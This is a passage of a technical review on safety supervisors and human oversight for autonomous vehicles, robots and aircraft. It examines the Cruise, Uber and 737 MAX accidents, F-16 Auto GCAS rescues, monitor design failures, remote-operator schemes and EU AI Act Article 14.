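Here $x_k$ is the state $k$ steps after the intervention, $X_{safe}$ is the safe set, and $X_{MRC}$ is the part of $X_{safe}$ that counts as a minimal risk condition. Both sets depend on what has gone wrong. For example, a standstill on a hill is no longer a stable state if the brakes have failed.

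The definition sets no deadline, because $K$ can be any finite number. A car that drives with faulty equipment for an hour before it parks satisfies the condition as long as nothing goes wrong on the way. Designers have to add a time limit based on how long the remaining equipment can be trusted.

Researchers have proved such properties at two levels. At one level, they model the system as a set of modes, such as "normal driving" and "safe stop", and use formal logic to verify that a fault always leads to the right mode. Some methods also generate the switching logic automatically from the requirements. Zheng and colleagues find an "abstraction gap" here because it is hard to show that a guarantee about modes also holds for a real vehicle making an emergency stop at high speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², but needs 50 metres on a wet road where it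 manages only 4 m/s². If there were a wall 40 metres ahead, the car would hit it on the wet road, but a model that contains only the step from "safe stop" to "stopped" gives the same proof for both roads.

The other group of methods works with the vehicle's actual path. A method by Pek and Althoff checks during driving that the car always has a verified path to a safe state. It accounts for braking distances but assumes that other road users behave as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If they don't, the stop itself may cause a collision.

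Both approaches usually assume that the system detects the fault immediately and correctly. Zheng and colleagues also criticise current designs for rarely linking the formal definition to the regulatory meaning of a minimal risk condition, and for not adequately accounting for how a fail-safe manoeuvre depends on perception. An accident in San Francisco shows how important this dependence on perception can be.

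### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 30 km/h. It ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The Collision Detection Subsystem selected this manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), it is part of the automated driving system and is responsible for detecting a collision and choosing the response. The car pulls over out of traffic after many collisions and stays where it is after others. Neither the recall report nor Exponent's analysis attributes the decision to a separate safety supervisor, although Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis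 before publishing it.

Exponent's report for Cruise identifies two errors behind the movement. The subsystem works out where an impact occurred from the positions of tracked objects just before it. By then the lidars could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the subsystem placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the programmed response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop.

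Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which makes this a performance limitation. The critical error was about the pedestrian's location. The car had also stopped recognising her as a person, but that did not affect this decision, because the system treats every object that is not a vehicle as a pedestrian when it chooses its response to a collision.

A check on the wheels ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state almost six seconds after the impact, and the car stopped three seconds later. It might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres, according to the investigation findings described in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The wheel check resembles a supervisor's monitor more closely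 than the Collision Detection Subsystem does. It helped without detecting a person because it measured the car's movement and did not depend on the perception that had failed.

Koopman points out that the degraded state the car entered only slows it gradually, although Exponent calls the reaction an immediate stop. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped the car in less than a second, even from its highest speed during the manoeuvre. A gradual stop is a bad response when a person is under the car, although it is reasonable when a wheel slips in traffic.

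Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff before it moved. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. He suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to clear the road quickly, because its cars had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic. He argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone under the vehicle. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

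The case for waiting is strong on a city street with a 25 mph limit, where a few seconds in the lane add little danger, but weaker in a motorway tunnel, where a stationary car can cause a second accident. The term "minimal risk condition" makes this trade-off easy to miss. Koopman notes that SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not the lowest possible risk. The manoeuvre to reach that condition can also be more dangerous than staying put. The formal definition requires a safe path as well as a safe destination, but a check of the path would have found nothing wrong if it had used the same false position for the pedestrian.

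Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless systems and updated the subsystem. It said a car with the update would have remained stationary in this accident. The update corrects the response to a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, but a simpler rule might protect against more errors of this kind. Under this rule, the car would remain stationary after any collision with something other than a vehicle until a person had looked at the scene, so the software would not need to locate the impact correctly. Koopman also advises readers to assume that both investigation reports, which Cruise commissioned, present the company as favourably as possible.

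### Giving control back

The reason for the intervention determines who should return control to the primary controller. If a person came too close, the supervisor can return control automatically once that person has left. It should first check that the machine is well inside the recoverable set and that the primary controller's proposals are acceptable again. It can check the proposals while the fallback controller is still in control, as ARGUS does.

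The check before the robot restarts needs better evidence than a recovered confidence score. In Negri's hazard analysis, relying on that score restarts the robot too early. Directly measuring the space in front of the robot would prevent this.

After a fault, automatic return is riskier, because a loose cable may work again for a minute and then fail. Cruise defined a degraded state as the presence of "one or more latched failures". A latched failure stays on record until a repair or a defined reset clears it, even if the symptom disappears. From DS2 upwards, the car received no new trips until staff had dealt with the problem, and from DS3 upwards, staff had to retrieve it from the road. However, a false fault report can also strand a car. After a collision, or when the system cannot determine what happened, a remote human overseer should confirm that the car can move safely.

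Another problem is that the system can switch repeatedly between controllers. Zheng and colleagues' basic rule puts the primary controller in charge while a safety value $V(x)$ is at least $\delta$, a small positive margin, and the fallback controller in charge otherwise. Control therefore returns to the primary controller as soon as $V$ is back at $\delta$. For the warehouse robot, $V$ can be the distance $h$ that would remain after full braking. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.3 metres. Under full braking $h$ stays constant, so a measurement error of a few centimetres is enough to lift the measured value over the threshold and start another cycle of acceleration and braking.

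The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. The supervisor might take over when $h$ falls below 0.3 metres and return control only when $h$ exceeds 1.5 metres. Since braking does not increase $h$, the robot now stops about 0.3 metres from the person and waits until the gap has grown to 1.5 metres. If the obstacle is a pallet, however, the gap never grows, so the robot needs another way to start moving again, such as a restricted mode in which it may reverse slowly, or help from a human overseer.

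Gradual faults can also cause repeated switching. When a sensor slowly loses its calibration, the fault detector may alternate between "working" and "failed". One method in the review avoids switching by continuously widening the safety margin as perception becomes less certain. This method depends on a good estimate of that uncertainty. If a learned model underestimates the uncertainty in an unfamiliar scene, the margin will be too small.

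Limiting how many times the primary controller can automatically regain control is a cruder safeguard but easier to verify. For example, a car whose supervisor has taken over three times in ten minutes could end its trip at the next suitable place. Without such a limit, the supervisor may keep a failing primary controller in service by repeatedly correcting it.

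## Have supervisors prevented accidents, and have they caused any?

Supervisors have both prevented and caused accidents. The best-documented rescues come from Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, which protects aircraft flown by people. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft then fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, flying nearby, told the student three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have covered in about three seconds at the dive's average speed.

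The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Probably nothing else could have saved the aircraft, because the cockpit voice and the instructor could only warn the student, who could not respond while unconscious.

### Counting the rescues

The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the laboratory and NASA, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the head of the company's Israeli branch as saying "at least" that many. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) gives 11 aircraft but quotes a claim that 15 people are alive because of the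 system. Some F-16s have two seats, so 15 is possible, but the sources may have counted differently.

Calling an event a rescue also means judging what would have happened without the system. In the first rescue, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact. The pilot was presumably conscious and might have pulled up unaided, although the system acts so late that there was almost no time left to do so.

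The number of crashes is a better test than the number of rescues. Lockheed Martin attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, and the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* reports that the F-16 system has had none since its introduction. If that is right and the 12 rescues are real, the system has succeeded 12 times out of 12. This rules out a success rate below about 78% with 95% confidence, so 12 successes are consistent with the laboratory's claim but far too few to confirm it.

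### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Auto GCAS has three main requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid hitting the ground. Doing no harm means the recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the airframe or send the aircraft out of control, and the pilot must always be able to intervene. When there is doubt that the danger is real or that the manoeuvre would help, the system does nothing, according to the FAA VAIL Project. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

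This order makes sense because pilots who experience too many needless "fly-ups" will switch the system off, and then it can't protect them from hitting the ground. A needless fly-up can also endanger pilots by distracting or disorienting them.

Rescues are also very rare compared with flights. By 2016, according to Air Combat Command, more than 600 F-16s had the system. If we assume each flew 200 times a year, the fleet would make about 120,000 flights annually, and the count so far suggests about one rescue a year. One false fly-up in every 1,000 flights would then mean about 120 false interventions for each rescue, which is why the bound on false interventions is so strict.

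Engineers kept false interventions rare mainly by having the system act late, within the 1.5 seconds that the 1995 pilot study suggested. To wait that long, the system needs precise navigation, a good model of how the aircraft will respond and a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers further reduced the potential for nuisance after 2010 by working on the path prediction, the recovery manoeuvres, the altitude buffers and the pilot's interface. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied trust in the system, use the term "nuisance budget". The term is useful because pilots stop accepting the supervisor after too many false interventions.

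Acting late also leaves little margin if the map is wrong or the aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted. Tests can address the risk of a slow climb better than the risk of a wrong map. According to Air Combat Command, the test programme that ended in 2010 recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those fly-ups were representative, the chance that a fly-up fails is below about one in 550, with 95% confidence. But this figure covers only fly-ups that began, so it is little evidence about dives in which the system might fail to react at all.

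The order of priorities also assumes that the pilot is usually right. When it is unclear whether Auto GCAS should intervene, it leaves control with a trained person who does not want to crash. A supervisor that followed the same rule with a learned controller would leave control with the component whose errors it is meant to catch. Intervening in unclear cases makes more sense for a warehouse robot that can stop safely. Neither rule suits a driverless car on a motorway well, because both braking and carrying on can be dangerous.

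Other operators evidently find the record convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the F-35 received the system in 2019, Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life, though this is only a forecast.

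### Learned agents in a fighter, and an automatic landing

Far fewer flights with a learned primary controller have been published. The best known are those of the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force converted into a test aircraft. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it to fly learned agents in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Automatic limits could disengage the agent and return control to the safety pilots on board, who could also disengage it themselves.

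In April 2024, DARPA and the Air Force announced that the programme had made 21 test flights since December 2022 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights.

The flights suggest that a team can change a learned controller quickly if safety does not depend on that controller alone. They are weak evidence of safety, because 21 flights without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 13% per flight. The headline figures also omit how often the automatic limits intervened, so it is unclear whether the agents flew well or the limits repeatedly corrected them.

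Another recent success is ambiguous for a different reason. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Garmin's Emergency Autoland took over. It selected an airport near Denver, contacted air traffic control and landed the plane. Garmin called this the first real emergency the system had handled from start to finish, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*.

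The automatic radio message described the crew as incapacitated, which led to reports that the pilots had been unconscious. The operator denied this. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks, stayed awake and decided to let the system finish, ready to take over if necessary. They would probably have landed safely without it, so counting the case as a prevented accident would overstate the system's benefit. The case is still good evidence that a fallback controller can complete a whole landing, which is far harder than a pull-up lasting a few seconds.

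### A wrong property

Supervisors and similar functions have also caused harm or failed to prevent it, for various reasons. On 12 May 1997, the displays of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went blank during a series of stalls. A monitor meant to detect a faulty data bus treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of one, but the stalling aircraft really was rolling faster than that. The crew recovered and landed in Miami.

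Littlewood and Rushby point out that the designers wanted to detect a broken bus but measured something else. The limit of 40 degrees per second probably looked generous for normal flight, but an aircraft leaves the range of normal flight when it is in trouble, so such a rule tends to give false alarms at the worst time. An average rate of false interventions would not show this. A monitor that intervenes wrongly once in a million hours may still be unacceptable if it is likely to do so while the crew is struggling to control the aircraft.

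A better test would have checked for the fault more directly. Littlewood and Rushby mention checksums, short codes computed from the data before transmission and checked on arrival. A checksum can reveal that the bus has corrupted a value, however unusual the value is.

Any supervisor for a car or robot has the same weakness if it treats unusual readings as faulty. A skidding car produces readings that never occur in ordinary driving. If the supervisor discards them, it loses its best information just when that information is needed.

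### A wrong input

A supervisor can also apply a sound rule to false data. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Western Australia, when it twice pitched down without a command from the pilots. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first without apparent effect. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

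The function that acted protects against stalling. It monitors the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and lowers the nose if that angle becomes too large. This is the right response to a real stall, but one of the aircraft's three air data units had begun to send brief, false spikes, some of which indicated a very high angle.

The designers had expected spikes and built the flight control computers to filter them. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report from 2011, when one value deviated too far from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted current data again. This works for a single spike, but a second spike that arrives 1.2 seconds after the first comes just as the hold ends, so the computers treat it as real.

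The investigators knew of no other case in which this weakness had led to a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on this type and the related A340. One such flight in 28 million hours is a very low rate of false interventions compared with most monitors, but over a hundred people were still injured because the function could move the whole aircraft sharply and immediately.

Airbus revised the filtering algorithm afterwards. Littlewood and Rushby note that it had no diverse backup, so the processing of sensor data was a single point of failure in a flight control system that otherwise relied on diversity. Counting the sensors would not reveal this weakness, because the aircraft had three and the algorithm still gave the protection function false data when one was faulty.

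### Too much authority

In both Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a function that could keep overriding the pilots acted on a wrong input. Boeing added this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle acceptably at high angles of attack, so it is not a safety supervisor in the strict sense. But it behaved much like one. It monitored the angle of attack during manual flight with the flaps up, and if the angle was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

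MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it up again, and after a few seconds MCAS repeated its command, more than 20 times in all. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Soon after take-off, its left sensor read 74.5 degrees and its right sensor about 15, so even a crude comparison of the two would have exposed the fault.

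According to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it within seconds. On that assumption, relying on a single sensor seemed acceptable and met the certification requirements. The manuals did not mention MCAS, so the design relied on pilots to diagnose a function they had never heard of. The failed sensor also set off other warnings that distracted them. The day before the accident, a different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric trim and reached their destination, which shows that the fault was survivable.

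During development, Boeing had also raised the largest movement that MCAS could command at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A function that may act once, by a small amount, can tolerate a bad sensor much better than one that may act strongly and repeatedly. The redesign, which American regulators approved in November 2020, reduced both the chance of a wrong input and the harm it could do:

- MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
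- It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.
- It can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. The redesigned MCAS therefore does not intervene when its sensors disagree, just as Auto GCAS does not intervene under uncertainty. Not intervening is acceptable for MCAS because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. If a supervisor were the only safeguard against a learned controller crashing the aircraft, it would need at least a third measurement, or a safe response that required no measurement.

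### Too little authority

In the A340 fuel emergency of 8 February 2005, the independent fuel monitor had too little authority. The warning computer discarded the monitor's alarm because one of the two main fuel computers still counted as healthy.

The designers probably feared false alarms, since the device had less sensor data than the main computers. But Littlewood and Rushby judge that a false alarm would have done little harm, because the pilots would have gone through the standard checks for a fuel problem and found nothing wrong. The designers gave up a valuable warning to avoid a minor nuisance. The investigators recommended changing the logic so that the device could always trigger the low-fuel warning.

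The suppression rule was also flawed because it made the monitor's warning depend on a judgment about whether the components it was supposed to back up were working, and that judgment was wrong. An independent sensor and computer are of little use if a third component can suppress their warning based on information from the primary system. Designers of autonomous vehicles are similarly tempted to suppress emergency braking whenever it interferes with the main controller. In the car involved in the 2018 Uber crash, the designers had disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving.

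Comparing the A340 with American 903 shows that "avoid false alarms" is too simple a rule. A false fuel warning takes a few minutes of the crew's time, whereas blank displays during a stall can lead to the loss of the aircraft. A supervisor can reasonably act on weak evidence if its response is mild and easy to reverse, but it needs better evidence before it takes a drastic step. Many designs could do both, warning early or modestly limiting speed at the first sign of trouble and intervening forcefully only once independent measurements agree. The F-16 in the Arizona dive worked this way, with voice warnings first and an automatic pull-up only when they went unanswered.

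### How far the record carries over

Nobody can calculate from this evidence whether supervisors have prevented more deaths than they have caused. The manufacturer and the Air Force announce the rescues, and both have an interest in a high number, while independent investigators examine the fatal accidents, usually in great detail. The published tallies leave out needless fly-ups, suppressed warnings and brief wrong interventions that did no harm. An operator with full records of these events could assess a supervisor much better than the public can.

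The aircraft also differ too much for a simple comparison. Auto GCAS protects military pilots who deliberately fly close to the ground and sometimes faint under high g-forces, so it has unusually many chances to prevent an accident. An airliner's protection functions act far less often and put hundreds of people at risk when they go wrong.

Most importantly, all of these aircraft had a human pilot on board. Pilots saved the A340 and American 903 after the monitoring had failed them, and on the A330 they regained control and landed at Learmonth. A driverless car would have to handle such failures with software alone. But the pilots also contributed to some of the danger by fainting or letting the aircraft stall.

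The closest a driverless machine's own monitor has come to a rescue is the wheel check that ended the dragging in the Cruise accident, but by then the car had already caused much of the harm. The monitoring errors apply to driverless machines more readily than the rescues do. A badly chosen limit, a filter that lets a false value through or a rule that silences a warning would do the same damage in a robot, where no pilot could correct it.

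## How should a supervisor and human overseers share responsibility?

The supervisor should handle dangers that leave only a second or two to react, and human overseers should make decisions when the machine can safely wait for them. Pilots made up for several of the monitoring failures in aircraft, but they sat at the controls and had trained for emergencies. Someone overseeing a driverless machine is often far away, may also be watching other machines, and can go weeks without having to intervene.

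| | Safety supervisor | Human overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Milliseconds to about a second | A second or two if already watching, possibly many minutes if remote and busy |
| Breadth of judgement | Only hazards that its designers anticipated and its sensors can measure | Can make sense of new situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through |
| Number of systems watched | One, without a break | One closely, or a fleet if few machines need help at once |
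| Accountability | None of its own, so its manufacturer and operator answer for it | Can be held responsible |

Making the overseer accountable improves safety only if that person has enough time and information to prevent the accident. Accountability is the easiest of these responsibilities to assign badly, because a company may be tempted to treat a person with a brake pedal as a safeguard even when they lack that time or information.

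### Four ways to divide the work

In many test vehicles, a person backs up the automation. The automation drives, its safety supervisor (if it has one) handles some of the dangers, and the person has to catch whatever both miss. This uses human judgement where the software is weakest, but it requires constant attention from someone who almost never has anything to do.

In Auto GCAS, the supervisor backs up a human pilot rather than the reverse. The pilot stays engaged because flying is the pilot's job, and the supervisor acts when no person could help. This arrangement has the best record in service, but it can't be used in a driverless vehicle, which has no driver to back up.

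The supervisor can also make the machine safe and then call a person to decide what happens next. The person no longer has to react quickly if the machine can wait safely where it is and somebody is free to answer.

Finally, people might only set the limits in advance and review the records afterwards. Written limits work best for situations that people foresaw. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that enforces such limits on a robot and also lets a person override it. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked about 96% of unauthorised actions before they started. It was less effective when conditions changed during an action, and the robot still continued unsafely in 22% of those cases.

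One machine can combine several of these arrangements. For example, Negri requires that warehouse operators see live safety indicators, which helps both with responding to a robot's call and with reviewing the limits later.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The final report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes three design decisions that left emergency braking largely to the operator.

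Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake.

Uber's own system then waited one second after it detected an emergency, defined as a situation that required very hard or very abrupt braking. During this "action suppression", the system checked whether the danger was real, and the operator could take over. Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

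The third decision concerned crashes that the system could no longer avoid within its braking limits. In these cases, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, but did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited for one second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

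Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake mattered as well as the one-second delay. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With the full braking that police measured on that road, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, not counting the time the brakes take to respond. Under Uber's limits, the impact speed would have been roughly 30 mph or more even without the delay.

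Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was supposed to handle pedestrians. But a British research organisation repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Volvo's system would probably have saved the pedestrian or at least made the crash much less severe.

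Uber expected the operator to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, recognise emergencies, and log unusual events on a tablet. Until about five months before the crash, two operators had shared this work. On the evening of the crash, the operator was alone and streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. The Board also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had increased the risk.

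These findings do not excuse the operator, but a more conscientious operator would have had the same badly designed job. A person was better able than Uber's software to recognise a pedestrian several seconds ahead, while a machine was far better able to brake in the last second. Uber's system withheld braking in that last second and relied on the operator to act.

After the crash, Uber resolved the technical conflict by changing the frequency of its own radars, and it left Volvo's braking switched on. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking due to false alarms.

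### Why people watch badly

The operator's inattention was extreme, but of a common kind. According to the NTSB, researchers have found that people in industrial control, air traffic control and aviation monitor automated systems less carefully than they should, a problem known as "automation complacency". The Board also found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of cars with driver assistance, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. It says research has consistently shown that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

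The problem gets worse as the automation improves, because people are less likely to notice rare failures. If a controller creates a danger once in 10,000 hours, an operator who watches it for 1,600 hours a year will encounter one about every six years. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times under computer control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Her recorded glances also show how little protection an inattentive overseer provides. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. If dangers arose at random and each required an immediate response, someone who looked away that often would miss at least a third of them, and so would reduce the accident rate by a factor of three at best. This is one person on one drive, but a safety case that credits an overseer with a hundredfold reduction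 would need strong evidence of much better attention.

Companies can improve operators' attention to some extent. Uber went back to two people per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift with a break after two, and installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber already had a camera pointed at the operator before the crash, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The new measures make sense for test drives, but they are expensive, and a chime can bring the operator's eyes back to the road without ensuring that the operator understands what is happening there.

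Remote monitoring does not solve this problem. Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues (2023) note in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* that remote operators may not consistently attend to every detail, so their design doesn't rely on the operator to notice danger.

### The connected dependability cage

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes a design for parcel delivery vans from the Technical University of Clausthal in Germany. A supervisor on board stops the van, and a remote operator assesses the situation and decides how the van may continue. The supervisor enforces two rules: the van must not hit static obstacles, and it may drive only if its camera images are valid.

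For the first rule, the supervisor calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering angle, and uses lidar to check whether anything is inside it. For the second, it measures the sharpness of the camera images and rejects those below a threshold. If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and never resumes driving by itself.

The remote operator then sees the camera images, the lidar points and the safe zone on a screen, and can choose between four modes:

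- fully autonomous driving, with the normal safe zone
- limited autonomous driving, at lower speed and with a smaller safe zone
- remote driving by the operator
- driving by a person in the van

Suppose a parked car narrows the road enough to intrude on the van's normal safe zone. The van stops. The operator sees that the van could pass slowly and selects the limited mode. If children run into the road, the operator waits until they have gone. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the delivery worker to remove them.

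The smaller zone can be just as safe, because a van at half the speed needs only a quarter of the braking distance. But if designers shrink the zone by more than the lower speed justifies, the operator accepts a risk that the supervisor would otherwise have prevented.

The tests so far show that the design can work, but not how reliable it is. Aniculaesei and colleagues first tried it on a model car and then on a full-size vehicle at a test track in Braunschweig. They drove the vehicle towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it always stopped at least 1 metre short. The vehicle also drove several laps without stopping unnecessarily. They tested the image check by covering the camera with a cloth, and tuned its threshold too.

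In 2022, Aslam and colleagues demonstrated the full sequence on a closed site in Hamburg. The vehicle stopped 1 metre from a parked car, the operator switched it to the limited mode, and it drove past and continued to its next delivery point. Neither paper reports failure rates or tests with moving obstacles. The demonstration used one vehicle, an on-site control room and a local wireless network, so it does not show how quickly an operator would respond if dozens of vans stopped at once.

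The design also makes the operator responsible for the driving task as soon as an emergency stop begins, before they can know what has happened. This is acceptable only because the van is braking to a standstill and the operator has no quick decision to make. On a motorway, the same transfer would make the operator responsible for a danger they had not yet seen.

### When the whole fleet needs help at once

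Requests for human help can back up when many vehicles need it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in already congested streets.

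Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the Californian regulator. Lights began to fail around noon without causing notable problems for the cars. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car counted as unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to fetch it after the rest.

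The number of stops includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion as well as those stopped at dark traffic lights. A city hearing summary by the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stops rather than cars. On average, each car in the area stopped about twice.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews on two calls. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

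None of these accounts describes the requests as coming from a separate safety supervisor, but a supervisor that waits for human approval would create the same load. Waymo has declined to disclose how many cars each remote worker handles, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose ten people look after 800 cars and take 30 seconds per answer, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car needs help once every two hours, about seven requests arrive per minute, and waits are short.

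If a power cut makes each car send a request after every ten minutes of driving, the queue grows until 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. The remaining 200 cars then send 20 requests a minute, which is all the staff can handle. Each car waits half an hour for an answer, drives for ten minutes and stops again. The fleet would approach this state within about half an hour. If the staff were doubled to 20, 400 cars would still be waiting at any time, each for ten minutes.

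The requests overwhelm the staff because they have a common cause and arrive together. A staffing plan based on the average day assumes they are independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two channels that both fail in fog. The same cause can also cut the connection between the vehicles and the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

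Waymo's main correction was to reduce how often its cars need individual answers from people. It can now mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives the cars enough context to cross most dark junctions without requesting confirmation. One human decision replaces hundreds of confirmations, which moves the human role from answering requests towards setting limits. Marking regions should work much better for foreseeable events, but a wrongly marked region would affect every car in it. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights.

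The SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. That seems reasonable. A supervisor that stops a car and waits for a person is only as effective as the staff who respond, so the safety case should state how many simultaneous requests the staff can handle and what the cars do when requests exceed that number.

### What European law requires

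Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
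- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

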